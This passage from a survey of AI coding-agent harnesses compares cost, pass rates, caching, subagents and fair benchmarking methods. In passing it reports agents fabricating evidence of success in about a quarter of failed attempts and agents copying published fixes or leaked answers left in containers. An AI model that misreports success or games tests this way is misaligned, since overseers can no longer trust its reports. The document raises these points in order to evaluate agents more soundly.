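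Planning helped the weak model keep working, but its main benefit for the two strongest models was lower cost, because it helped them stop sooner. It cut Mistral's cost per attempt on Terminal-Bench by about 40% while lowering its pass rate by 2.2 points, or two tasks. It cut the largest Nemotron model's cost by about 4% on terminal tasks and 30% on code repair, while lowering its pass rates by one and two points, respectively. On code repair, the savings came mostly from less testing after the model's edits.

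### Checks before finishing

Checks can help an agent that would otherwise submit faulty work, but they waste money if the agent already checks its work thoroughly. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found both situations in different generations of the same model family. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from scratch. The agent can run the original program for comparison, but it can't see the tests that determine its score.

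On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. When Lyu and colleagues told it to record the original program's behaviour before starting and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing, its score rose to 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without this instruction, and newer models in the family generally checked more of their own work. A check that helps one model a lot may therefore add little to its successor.

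Most terminal tasks don't provide a correct program to compare against, so the agent has to derive its checks from the instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed attempts. This is a reason to prefer checks that the harness runs itself. StateM can run such checks in its stages.

### Stopping to report a problem

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested changing one instruction in an agent based on Codex. The original instruction told the agent to continue until it had completed the task. The new one told it to continue while confident, but if it met a problem, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". A script received the report and replied with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if needed, but no advice about the problem.

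The table compares the effects on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with undisclosed rules. Costs are based on tokens weighted roughly by price.

| Model and reasoning effort | Terminal-Bench score | Terminal-Bench cost | ARC-AGI-3 score | ARC-AGI-3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | +0.94 points | +1% | +7.29 points | +52% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | +0.94 points | −15% | +1.91 points | +25% |
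| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | +2.25 points | +1% | +6.52 points | +2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | −1.50 points | +3% | +1.37 points | +17% |

Chance could explain all the terminal results. Each score averages two or three runs of 89 tasks, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is at least 2.2 points at a 13% flip rate. The instruction may have a small effect on terminal tasks, but this test can't detect it.

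The game results are more consistent. Scores rose with all four settings on ARC-AGI-3, which Rodionov used to develop the instruction. They also rose in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, which wasn't used to choose it. The maze gains reached 5.2 points, but costs rose by 7% to 40%. Rodionov can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reconsidering a problem and how much from doing more computation.

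The difference may arise because game agents have to discover the rules and can persist with a wrong theory, so a prompt to reread the description helps them. Terminal tasks usually state the goal, and failed commands often return an explanation. Terminal-Bench's time limits may also make pauses more harmful.

Rodionov also had a script restart the game after a loss instead of leaving that decision to the model. The ARC-AGI-3 description already included an instruction to restart, but using the script raised scores further. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the score rose from 34.9% to 45.9% while the cost tripled. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the score rose by 2.4 points and the cost by 5%. A harness can therefore help by making an agent follow a procedure reliably, even if the agent already has the instructions.

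### Raters and monitors

A rater can choose among several finished attempts, or watch a single attempt and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Choosing among finished attempts gave a modest gain in the harness-search study described earlier. Most of the extra cost of this method usually comes from producing the attempts.

Catching an error early is harder. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge, from the opening parts of 600 attempts, half of them failures, whether each was already past recovery. It identified 18% of the lost cases when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the main requirements. About 82% of its warnings were correct, but fewer than one failure in ten triggered a warning before recovery became impossible.

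A monitor like this would mostly save money by ending hopeless attempts. In 82% of failures, the agent kept working after the point of no recovery. The most wasteful agents repaired the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. But ending every attempt that received a warning would be premature or wrong nearly one time in five.

### Subagents

Subagents can work at the same time, and each starts with an empty conversation. This can reduce the amount of text the harness sends repeatedly. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, give a general formula for this effect. If every step adds c tokens to the history, the repeated text over T steps is

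one agent: c × T(T − 1) / 2

m agents with T/m steps each: c × T(T/m − 1) / 2

For a 40-step task, one agent processes 780c tokens of repeated history, while four agents process 180c in total. This saving assumes that no agent needs information from the others. In practice, they may have to read the same files, exchange results and fix incompatible work.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with four methods of dividing the work among at most four agents, all in Codex CLI. Their own method, SAIGE, starts a subagent only when the remaining work seems to depend on a single earlier result. The other three, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and GoA, are existing methods. The table gives pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and total tokens in millions.

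| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tokens | GPT-5.6 Luna | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 483 | 77.1% | 827 |
| SAIGE | 75.5% | 511 | 75.1% | 938 |
| TDAG | 71.5% | 555 | 73.1% | 1,007 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3% | 545 | 71.9% | 1,037 |
| GoA | 67.5% | 637 | 69.1% | 1,183 |

Yuan and colleagues didn't give every method the same token budget, but the single agent scored highest while using the fewest tokens, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. Its lead over SAIGE is small enough to be due to chance. But on everyday assistant tasks, SAIGE raised DeepSeek's score from 53.6% to 71.8% with about the same number of tokens. Those tasks are easier to divide than terminal tasks, where each step often depends on many earlier ones.

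Lyu and colleagues compared scores with and without subagents, at equal time and at equal cost. On randomly chosen tasks that involved building a whole program or library, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the total cost. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. The gain from subagents was in partial credit, so they may not have completed any more programs.

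Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks. On the database task, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77% with subagents, but telling a single agent to check against the original program had already raised its score to 75% for much less money. Subagents added only two points to GPT-6.1 Sol's 88%.

The best evidence that subagents can improve the best result agents achieve comes from three hard tasks that Lyu and colleagues ran for up to 20 hours of agent time. A group of agents usually overtook a single agent late in the run at equal cost, unless the group's code broke. Restarting a single agent with an empty conversation also sped up its early progress on all three tasks, so part of the benefit came from fresh context rather than from having several agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these long runs with subagents cost an average of about $500 each, compared with less than $20 for an ordinary run.

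A model may rarely use subagents even when its harness offers them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that on questions about large codebases, Claude Opus 4.6 started a subagent in 96.5% of attempts in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 1.1% of attempts in Gemini CLI. Adding subagents to a harness could therefore multiply one model's cost while barely changing another's.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

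Developers add and revise all these parts over time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the accumulated changes helped. The study ran the same Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line harness, on 50 code repairs, with two attempts per task.

The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant upward trend, while tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Pass rates for individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, a spread of 16 points. Given how often the two attempts disagreed, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 10 points among 35 equally good releases, so some releases probably differed in quality.

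Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the higher token use to an 8% longer opening prompt and 18% more turns. If each turn had added as much text as before, these changes would have raised token use by only about 27% to 39%. It rose 71%, so each turn probably added more text as well.

Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presented tool output. The pass rate stayed at 26%, but token use rose by 52%. The new version passed all the project's automated tests, none of which checked token use.

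## Where cost differences come from and how to count them

Qwen Code's longer opening prompt raised its token use by adding the same amount of text to every call. Its extra turns also used more tokens, because each one added a new call containing everything that came before it.

A course by Vercel, a web hosting company, illustrates this with an agent that reads three files and summarises them. The inputs to its five calls are 1,200, 2,800, 4,100, 8,900 and 9,200 tokens. The provider bills for all 26,200 input tokens, not just the 9,200 in the last call.

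### How input grows with each step

Suppose every call starts with a fixed preamble of P tokens, containing the system prompt and the tool definitions. Each step then adds g tokens to the history, from the model's command and the computer's output. The first call has P tokens of input, the second has P + g, and call number S has P + g(S − 1). The total over S steps is

total input = S × P + g × S(S − 1) / 2

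Doubling the number of steps doubles the preamble's part of the total and roughly quadruples the history's part. The table shows the effect with g = 1,000, using preamble sizes and step counts from Liu and Han.

| Preamble | Steps | Input from the preamble | Input from the history | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,600 tokens | 104 | 1.7 million | 5.4 million | 7.1 million |
| 800 tokens | 141 | 0.1 million | 9.9 million | 10.0 million |

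The lighter harness's preamble is about a twentieth as long as the heavier one's, but the lighter harness processes 41% more input because it takes 37 more steps. On short tasks, the heavier harness processes more input. If both finished in 20 steps, it would process 522,000 tokens and the lighter one 206,000. With these numbers, the preamble makes up more than half of the heavier harness's input until about step 34, so a long preamble looks more expensive on a test set of easy tasks than on a set of hard ones.

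Long preambles and high turn counts can also amplify each other's effect on cost. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code had a fixed preamble 12 to 15 times as long as Pi's, took 2 to 7 times as many turns, and cost 5 to 30 times as much per success, at similar success rates. As an illustration, suppose Pi has a 2,000-token preamble and takes 20 turns, again with g = 1,000. Making the preamble 13 times as long would triple the total input, and doubling the number of turns would multiply it by 3.7. Doing both would multiply it by 7.9.

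A harness can also change g by leading the model to read more. *ShellBench* (2026), which tested eleven models on everyday tasks, found that models in Claude Code read 61% more file text and made 59% more tool calls than their own averages across harnesses. The ten models measured in all five harnesses averaged 500,000 input tokens per run in Claude Code and 192,000 in Pi. Output differed less, averaging 10,800 tokens in Claude Code and 7,800 in Pi.

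The formula assumes that the harness never trims the history. Trimming keeps later calls from growing, so a long attempt costs less than the formula predicts. But trimming can interfere with caching.

### What caching does to the bill

The prompt-caching discount applies only to text that matches the beginning of a recent call. If the harness only adds text to the end of the conversation, nearly all of each call qualifies.

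At the Opus 4.7 prices given earlier, ordinary input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.50. Anthropic charges 25% more than the ordinary price, or $6.25 per million, for text it stores in the cache. The table applies these prices to the two harnesses in the example, assuming the cache never expires.

| Preamble | Steps | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
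| 16,600 tokens | 104 | $35.41 | $4.23 |
| 800 tokens | 141 | $49.91 | $5.80 |

Caching cuts both harnesses' bills by about 88%, so the ratio between them barely changes. But if only the lighter harness used caching, the heavier one would go from being 27% cheaper to costing six times as much. OpenHands's price per token on TerminalWorld is probably high because it lacked this kind of discount.

Real savings are usually smaller than 88%. The blog post *aftermarket harnesses* cites a study of 500 long agent sessions in which caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%. Cached text expires, and a harness can also lose the discount by changing old text. If it shortens the output of step 10, everything after that point no longer matches the previous call, so the provider charges full price for it. According to Goose's *Smart Context Management*, Goose summarises older tool outputs in the background by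 default. This reduces input but may also lose part of the discount.

The Belgian research institute imec warns in *Does your harness matter more than your model?* that caching errors and agents stuck in loops can have a major effect on the bill. In its tests on coding tasks, the cost per solved task ranged from $0.35 to $0.70 depending on the combination of model and harness.

Caching also raises output's share of the bill. If the model writes 300 of the 1,000 new tokens at each step, output costs $0.78 over 104 steps, which is 2% of the bill without caching and 16% with it. A harness that makes the model write long explanations therefore raises the bill by a larger percentage when caching is used.

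Some prices also rise once a call passes a certain length. According to Goose's documentation, OpenAI has a higher price tier for calls above 272,000 input tokens. By default, Goose summarises the conversation at 225,000 tokens, or at 80% of the context window if that comes first, which normally keeps calls below that threshold.

### The forty-fold gap on Terminal-Bench Pro

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports the largest cost difference in a controlled terminal study. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each pairing had one attempt at each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, with a 15-minute limit per attempt. Goose and OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, but OpenCode had no setting for one.

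The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Turns | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 | 13,500 | 750 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 | 14,000 | 560 |
| OpenHands | Qwen | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 | 420,600 | 16,200 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 | 387,900 | 16,000 |
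| OpenCode | Qwen | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 | 573,900 | 26,400 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 | 711,600 | 25,900 |

Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Switching between the two models changed tokens per solved task by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.3. Vats and Golev conclude that harness choice affects cost much more than it affects pass rate.

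But Goose's 750 tokens per turn is hard to believe, because each call should contain the preamble, the task and the history so far. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses largely the same system prompt, including a playbook of four skills. That prompt alone might exceed 750 tokens, and a history that grows over 18 turns would push the average much higher.

The number, about 13,500 tokens, makes more sense as the length of the conversation after 18 turns than as the sum of all 18 calls.

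Goose records tokens for both the current turn ("total_tokens") and the whole session ("accumulated_total_tokens"), according to interface documentation hosted by Mintlify, which gives example values of 225 and 2,300. ccusage, a program that reports token use, also lists both fields in Goose's database and puts the accumulated one first. Vats and Golev write only that they used Goose's "total-only field", as supplied through Harbor, so it is unclear from the documentation which count they had. Readers should be able to check this in their published logs.

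The count may instead have covered the whole session but left out cached input. That would give almost the same number, because the new text added during an attempt totals roughly the length of the final conversation. Either way, the count would omit the resent history that makes up most of the total for the other two harnesses.

If Goose's figure is the size of the last call, we can estimate the gap between Goose and OpenCode. When calls grow steadily, the total is the number of calls multiplied by the average size of the first and last calls. The first call is between zero and the size of the last, so the total is 50% to 100% of the number of calls multiplied by the size of the last call. For Goose with Qwen, this gives 121,000 to 243,000 tokens per attempt, or 253,000 to 505,000 per solved task. With Qwen, OpenCode would then have used 2.3 to 4.5 times as many tokens as Goose, and with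 MiniMax, 1.7 to 3.3 times as many.

The token totals for the other harnesses may be too high because Vats and Golev added prompt, output and cached tokens. If the prompt count already included the cached tokens, they counted those tokens twice, and the true totals could be little more than half as large. The gap between Goose and OpenCode might then almost disappear.

Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely reasons for the gap. They argue that the 40-fold ratio is still reliable because Goose reports a total, but that argument holds only if the total covers every call.

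They also point to idle turns, in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two of these per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. Two idle turns out of 22 can account for perhaps a tenth to a fifth of OpenCode's tokens, which is far too little to produce a 40-fold gap.

The results still support the view that these harnesses have similar pass rates, although 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. For the largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, the 95% interval runs from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. The evidence on cost is weaker, and the 40-fold figure shouldn't be used until someone checks the logs.

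### Usage records that miss most of the input

Claude Code's records can cause a similar error. The documentation for zag-cli, a command-line tool, includes a sample record of a short session:

| Field | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 7 |
| Input written to the cache | 3,492 |
| Input read from the cache | 35,012 |
| Output | 97 |

The "input_tokens" field counts only ordinary input, so someone who read that field alone would record 7 tokens instead of 38,511. Counting every token at the same price would also be wrong, because the 3,492 tokens written to the cache are only 9% of the input but account for roughly half of the session's cost of about 2.5 cents.

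An error like this could also explain a 65-fold gap that Vats and Golev cite from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper. Claude Opus 4.5 used 256.9 million input tokens in one harness and 3.9 million in another, with pass rates 5.7 points apart. If the smaller number covers the usual five attempts at each of 89 tasks, it comes to about 8,800 input tokens per attempt. That is very little for a whole terminal task, but plausible if the count left out cached input.

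Arjmandi's tracking software made the opposite mistake by counting cached tokens twice for one harness. Both errors are easy to miss because the results still look like ordinary token counts. A quick check is to divide the total by the number of turns, since the average call can't be shorter than the preamble. A better check is to multiply the number of tokens of each kind by their price and compare the sum with the provider's bill.

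### HarnessTax

HarnessTax, the Berkeley and Arena study, applied the same prices to all 21 pairings of model and harness. Its name comes from *The Harness Tax*, a blog post by the company Portkey about the text that harnesses add to every call.

According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, the researchers drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Lite, a set of relatively simple code repairs, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They calculated costs from token use and the providers' list prices on 1 September 2026, which excluded subscriptions and special discounts. For the code repairs, they blocked internet access so agents couldn't look up the answers.

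*The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that running the same model on SWE-bench Lite cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much per attempt in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code.

None of the 42 comparisons of success rates was statistically significant. But each covered only one benchmark's 30 tasks, so at a 13% flip rate it could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 11 percentage points.

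Claude Fable 5's results fit the account of caching and growing history given above. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that the model passed about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses and cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi, though Claude Code's first call contained ten times as much text. The difference in cost can be smaller than the difference in first-call text because later calls also contain the history and caching makes the repeated preamble cheap.

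Two of the study's design choices may have affected the cost gaps. Each harness ran at its own high-effort setting, and these settings aren't equivalent, so some of the extra cost may come from additional reasoning. The researchers also capped every attempt at 100 turns, which limits the cost of the longest attempts, where resending the history is most expensive.

### FrontierHarness

The largest comparison on terminal tasks is FrontierHarness, run by Runta, a company that sells computing environments for agents. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* (2026) covers 22 harness configurations, five models and 62 tasks, with four attempts at each task, or 27,280 runs in total. The average cost per task varied between harnesses by a factor of 1.8 to 5.0, depending on the model.

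Runta has a commercial interest in readers believing that harness costs vary widely, because it advertises its own product as a way to use tokens efficiently. It ran the tests on that product, and its partner Baseten served all the models. This interest doesn't give Runta an obvious reason to favour one outside harness over another, but an independent repeat would be valuable.

Runta also calculated where the variation in cost came from, using logarithms so that a doubling counts equally for cheap and expensive models. The model accounted for 92.8%, the harness for 2.3%, and the particular pairing of the two, together with chance, for the remaining 4.9%. The model's share is high because the list prices of these models differ by a factor of 20 or more. For someone who has already chosen a model, only the other 7.2% matters, and about two-thirds of that comes from the pairing and chance rather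 than from the harness in general.

The rankings also changed a lot between models. Codex CLI had the lowest cost per task with GLM-5.3 but ranked 16th with Kimi K3, and the median harness moved 11 of the 22 places. Runta also chose a best-value harness for each model, based on cost per solved task and pass rate, and the choice was different for every model. When Runta repeatedly redrew the task sample, Codex CLI remained the best choice for GLM-5.3 in 99.6% of draws. The choices for the other four models remained the best in only 25% to 53% of draws, so they aren't reliable.

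FrontierHarness supports the "mostly cost" view less than its headline suggests. Averaged over the five models, the harnesses' pass rates ranged from 50.6% to 61.9%, while cost per task varied by a factor of about 1.6. If 13% of results flip between reruns, chance alone would typically spread 22 equally good harnesses over only about three percentage points, so most of the 11-point range is probably real for these tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the range in pass rate is a little over 40% as large as the range in cost.

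These pass rates don't show whether the better harnesses raised the models' maximum capability. All the models ran at maximum reasoning effort under time limits of 15 minutes to 8 hours, so slow harnesses may have lost points on tasks with shorter limits.

### Failed attempts, averages and waiting time

The result of a cost comparison can depend on whether it uses cumulative or final token counts, and cached or full prices. It can also depend on whether the researchers include failed attempts, use means or medians, and measure money or waiting time. The Runta dashboard for the first version of FrontierHarness shows how much these last choices matter. It covers Kimi K3 on 30 tasks, with one attempt per task in each configuration.

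| Harness | Pass rate | Median cost, solved tasks only | Median cost, all tasks | Median time, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 50.0% | $0.06 | $3.24 | 6 min 27 s |
| Pi | 60.0% | $0.07 | $2.43 | 7 min 33 s |
| Exo Harness | 53.3% | $0.07 | $1.05 | 6 min 17 s |
| Codex | 66.7% | $0.12 | $3.47 | 6 min 43 s |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | 56.7% | $0.12 | $4.72 | 5 min 41 s |
| Claude Code | 63.3% | $0.29 | $18.34 | 9 min 38 s |

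OpenCode was the cheapest of the twelve configurations when only solved tasks counted, but the fourth cheapest when failures counted too. The most expensive harness cost 4.7 times as much as the cheapest on solved tasks and 17.5 times as much on all tasks. Leaving out failures favours harnesses that spend a lot on failed attempts and harnesses that solve only easy tasks.

The median cost per attempt can't be used to predict a bill, because it doesn't reflect how expensive the costliest attempts are. If nine attempts cost $0.10 each and one costs $10, the median is $0.10 but the average is $1.09. Cost per solved task therefore has to be calculated from the average.

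Runta's labels are also inconsistent. Its later post describes the roughly 17-fold gap as a difference in "median cost per pass", but the dashboard labels the underlying figures as the median cost per task. Claude Code's $18.34 is also odd as a median, because Claude Code solved 19 of the 30 tasks and half of those cost no more than $0.29 each. For the median over all 30 to be $18.34, at least four of the solved tasks must have cost at least that much. That is possible but worth checking against the individual runs.

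In version 1.1, Runta averaged the cost of each task's attempts and then divided the overall average by the pass rate. This is close to the cost per solved task used here, except that it leaves out attempts with no recorded price. If a harness's failed attempts are more likely to lack a price, the harness will look cheaper than it is.

Harnesses usually differ less in waiting time than in cost, and the fastest harness isn't always the cheapest. On *ShellBench*, the slowest harness took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long as the fastest, depending on the model. OpenClaw was the slowest overall, with a median of 2.86 minutes per run, compared with 1.31 for Pi. In the table above, DeepSeek's Minimal mode was the fastest harness, but its median cost over all tasks was higher than most others'.

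Whether time or money matters more depends on whether someone is waiting for the agent to finish. On solved tasks, Claude Code's median cost was $0.17 higher than that of DeepSeek's Minimal mode, and its median time was four minutes longer. If a developer whose time costs $60 an hour sits idle for those four minutes, the wait costs $4, far more than the $0.17. The extra time costs almost nothing if the agent runs overnight.

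## How to run a fair comparison across harnesses

A harness comparison can be fair in three ways, depending on the question. Running every harness with its default settings shows which one a user should choose. Running them all with the same reasoning effort, instructions and time shows whether their designs matter when those settings are equal. Spending equal effort tuning each one shows how well it could work for someone willing to configure it.

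Liu and Han compared harnesses almost as shipped. They matched the step limit, network access and the point at which a harness shortens the conversation, and left most other settings alone. Vats and Golev matched settings more closely by giving three harnesses largely the same system prompt. This removes a difference that might distort the result, but also some of what each harness's makers built.

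Equal tuning is the hardest condition to arrange. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) compared seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 code repairs. One was a version of GenericAgent that a model had revised after seeing its results on those same 350 tasks. The revision raised the pass rate by 3 to 7 points, depending on the model, but Zheng and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair win because no other harness had the same help.

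The best way to separate cost from capability is to let each harness keep its own prompts, tools and stopping rules while matching everything outside the harness, such as the task, the model's settings, the computer and the time limit.

### Pin the versions

The experimenter should first record the exact harness release and turn off automatic updates. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) cites a count of 1.5 to 18 releases per week across five harnesses, so a harness such as Claude Code can change during an experiment. The experimenter should also record the settings, because the same release can be configured in many ways. Claude Code's documentation listed 185 settings in October 2026.

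The model behind a name can change too. While Liu and Han were running their tests, DeepSeek retired one model and began serving its successor under the same name. To guard against this, Arjmandi ran an automatic check before each batch of runs to see which model the provider was serving. Asking the model about itself doesn't work, since DeepSeek's model gave three different training cutoff dates.

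The check also has to use the same route as the experiment. Some services pass requests to several hosting companies, which may run differently compressed versions of a model. Arjmandi fixed one host for the DeepSeek runs, but at first the check used the service's default route.

The tasks need to be versioned too. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered benchmark releases with a digital fingerprint for each task, so that later fixes to a task can't change the benchmark unnoticed.

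### Check the connection to the benchmark

A harness can fail because of the software that connects it to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran the same harness, OpenClaw, with the same model, GLM 5.1, through two adapters. It solved 19.3% of tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs. (The June 2026 version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, and small errors in line numbers or spacing made 69.1% of the patches impossible to apply. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch. Among the patches that could be applied, about 62% passed with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one, so the adapter accounted for most of the 52-point gap. Testing OpenClaw only with the minimal adapter would have made it look like a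 very poor harness.

Terminal benchmarks grade the state of the computer, so they avoid this problem, but a harness can still start in the wrong folder or lack a program it needs. OpenCode, for instance, downloads its search program when it first runs, which fails without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without the program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one model on the 45 hardest tasks. On the larger set, the effect was only about two points, and its direction varied by model.

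A short trial can catch most such faults. The experimenter runs each harness on a few very easy tasks and checks the logs for missing programs, rejected tool calls and empty outputs. Arjmandi also tested the grader by confirming that the reference solution passed and the untouched starting files failed.

### Close the network and set equal limits

The agent should have access to the model but to no other source that might contain an answer, because agents with web access have copied published fixes. This restriction left Liu and Han with only 53 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A local copy of the necessary software packages would make more of the tasks usable.

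Answers can remain on the machine even when the network is closed. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their containers still held the project's later history, including the official fix. After they deleted that history, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate in OpenClaw fell by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's fell by 2. A harness that encourages the model to read the project's history would have had an unfair advantage.

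Every harness should get the same processor, memory and time limits, since a shortage of any of these can cause failures. Turn limits are less useful, because one harness may do in a single turn what another does in three, and some harnesses have no such setting. The turn limit, where one exists, should be high enough that attempts almost never reach it.

A tight token limit causes a similar problem. Liu and Han rescored one set of runs, counting an attempt as failed if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens. Without the limit, the three harnesses passed 82.7% to 82.9% of tasks. With it, Claude Code passed 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The model typically wrote the least in Claude Code and the most in mini-SWE-agent. Someone who saw only the limited scores would mistake this difference in token use for a large difference in capability.

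A fair comparison should measure how much the model reasons in each harness, because an effort setting of "high" may not mean the same thing in both. Liu and Han found that the Qwen models' reasoning per step in Claude Code was within 3% to 6% of that in OpenCode, even though only Claude Code sent an effort setting.

The experimenter must also decide what happens when an agent asks a question. Baltes and Treude treat this as a separate part of the design, because a helpful human reply can make an attempt succeed when it would otherwise have failed. The simplest fair rule is to give every harness the same automatic reply, or no reply at all.

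### Choose the pairings, runs and tasks

Detecting a pairing effect requires at least two models and two harnesses. A better design uses models from at least two makers and includes native, minimal and elaborate harnesses. The harnesses should differ in how they work. For example, *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of lightweight coding agents, runs every model in harnesses that range from mini-SWE-agent, where the model chooses each command, to Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of repair steps.

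Native assistants complicate this design because running a Claude model in Codex CLI or a GPT model in Claude Code may require translation software that puts the model at a disadvantage. Testing an open model from a third company can show whether a native assistant's lead carries over to that model. If it doesn't, translation problems could still be the reason, so the logs need checking.

Every pairing needs a rerun, since some pairings' results vary much more than others. The runs should also alternate between harnesses. If all the Claude Code runs are on Monday and all the OpenHands runs are on Friday, a slow server on one day could look like a harness effect.

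A second set of runs then uses a much larger time limit, and ideally many attempts per task, to check whether the weaker harness was merely slow.

The experimenter should use tasks that no team has used to improve its harness. This is hard to verify for public benchmarks, so private or newly written tasks are safer. The experimenter should also draw the tasks at random from the kind of work the comparison is meant to cover. In Arjmandi's selection, tasks on which the two native agents had disagreed made up 30% of the final test but only 9% of the original pool. Including more of these tasks makes differences easier to study, but the average no longer represents ordinary work.

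### Price every token from one list

The experimenter should calculate every bill from the same price list, with separate prices for ordinary input, cached input and output. Using one list keeps discounts and the time of day from affecting the comparison. DeepSeek, for example, halves its prices outside peak hours, so Zheng and colleagues applied the peak price to all DeepSeek runs. If a harness uses a second, cheaper model for jobs such as summaries, the bill should include that model's tokens too.

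A published cost should match the published token counts multiplied by the listed prices, and a mismatch suggests a token-counting error. With GLM 5.1, GenericAgent used 33.1 million uncached input tokens and 5.1 million output tokens. Two-thirds of its input came from the cache, which implies about 67 million cached tokens. At listed prices per million tokens of $1.40 for uncached input, $4.40 for output and $0.26 for cached input, the total is $86, which matches the cost that Zheng and colleagues report.

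### Decide in advance what counts as an infrastructure error

An outage at the model's provider is not evidence about the harness, so it shouldn't count as a failed attempt. But an experimenter who decides case by case which failures to exclude, after seeing the scores, can easily favour one harness, so the rule for exclusions should be in writing before the runs begin.

When the fault is temporary, the best remedy is to rerun the attempt from a clean start. Arjmandi allowed two retries and never repeated a graded attempt. The retries recovered most of the lost runs and left only 8 of 800 without a result. Repeating graded failures would give a harness extra chances to succeed.

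When a fault recurs every time, such as a harness that can't be installed on an old Linux image, the fairest comparison of capability uses only the tasks that every harness could attempt. Liu and Han did this with Claude Opus 5.5, comparing the three harnesses on the 391 tasks that all of them completed. But the installation failures matter to a buyer whose machines run old Linux, so a comparison of the harnesses as shipped should also give the score with those tasks counted as failures.

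If many tasks are missing, the experimenter should also calculate the score twice, once counting every missing attempt as a failure and once counting each as a success. If the ranking changes, the test can't show which harness is better.

Reaching a limit on time, turns, context or reply length counts as a result rather than an infrastructure error, because harnesses differ in how well they handle such limits. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 9.2 points lower than mini-SWE-agent. If Liu and Han had excluded every task on which either harness reached a limit or lost its attempt to a fault, the gap would have shrunk to 4.6 points, hiding much of a real weakness in OpenCode.

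The test script should also grade attempts that end in an error, because some may have solved the task. When Liu and Han tested DeepSeek's own harness, six attempts ended in an error, three of them after the harness had produced a passing solution.

### What Claw-SWE-Bench found

Zheng and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They ran seven harnesses with three models, three times each, with the network closed, a one-hour limit and a single price list. The table leaves out the harness that had been revised using the test tasks.

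| Model | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate | Highest ÷ lowest cost per attempt | Highest ÷ lowest cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 8.3 | 7.8 |

With 350 tasks and three runs, chance is unlikely to produce gaps of 10 to 24 points. GenericAgent had the lowest pass rate and the lowest cost with every model, and Hermes Agent had the highest pass rate. Switching from GenericAgent to Hermes with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tripled the cost and raised the pass rate by 10 points. On the cost-share scale, cost accounts for about 89% of that change, compared with 67% for Qwen 3.6-flash, where the pass rate rose by 24 points.

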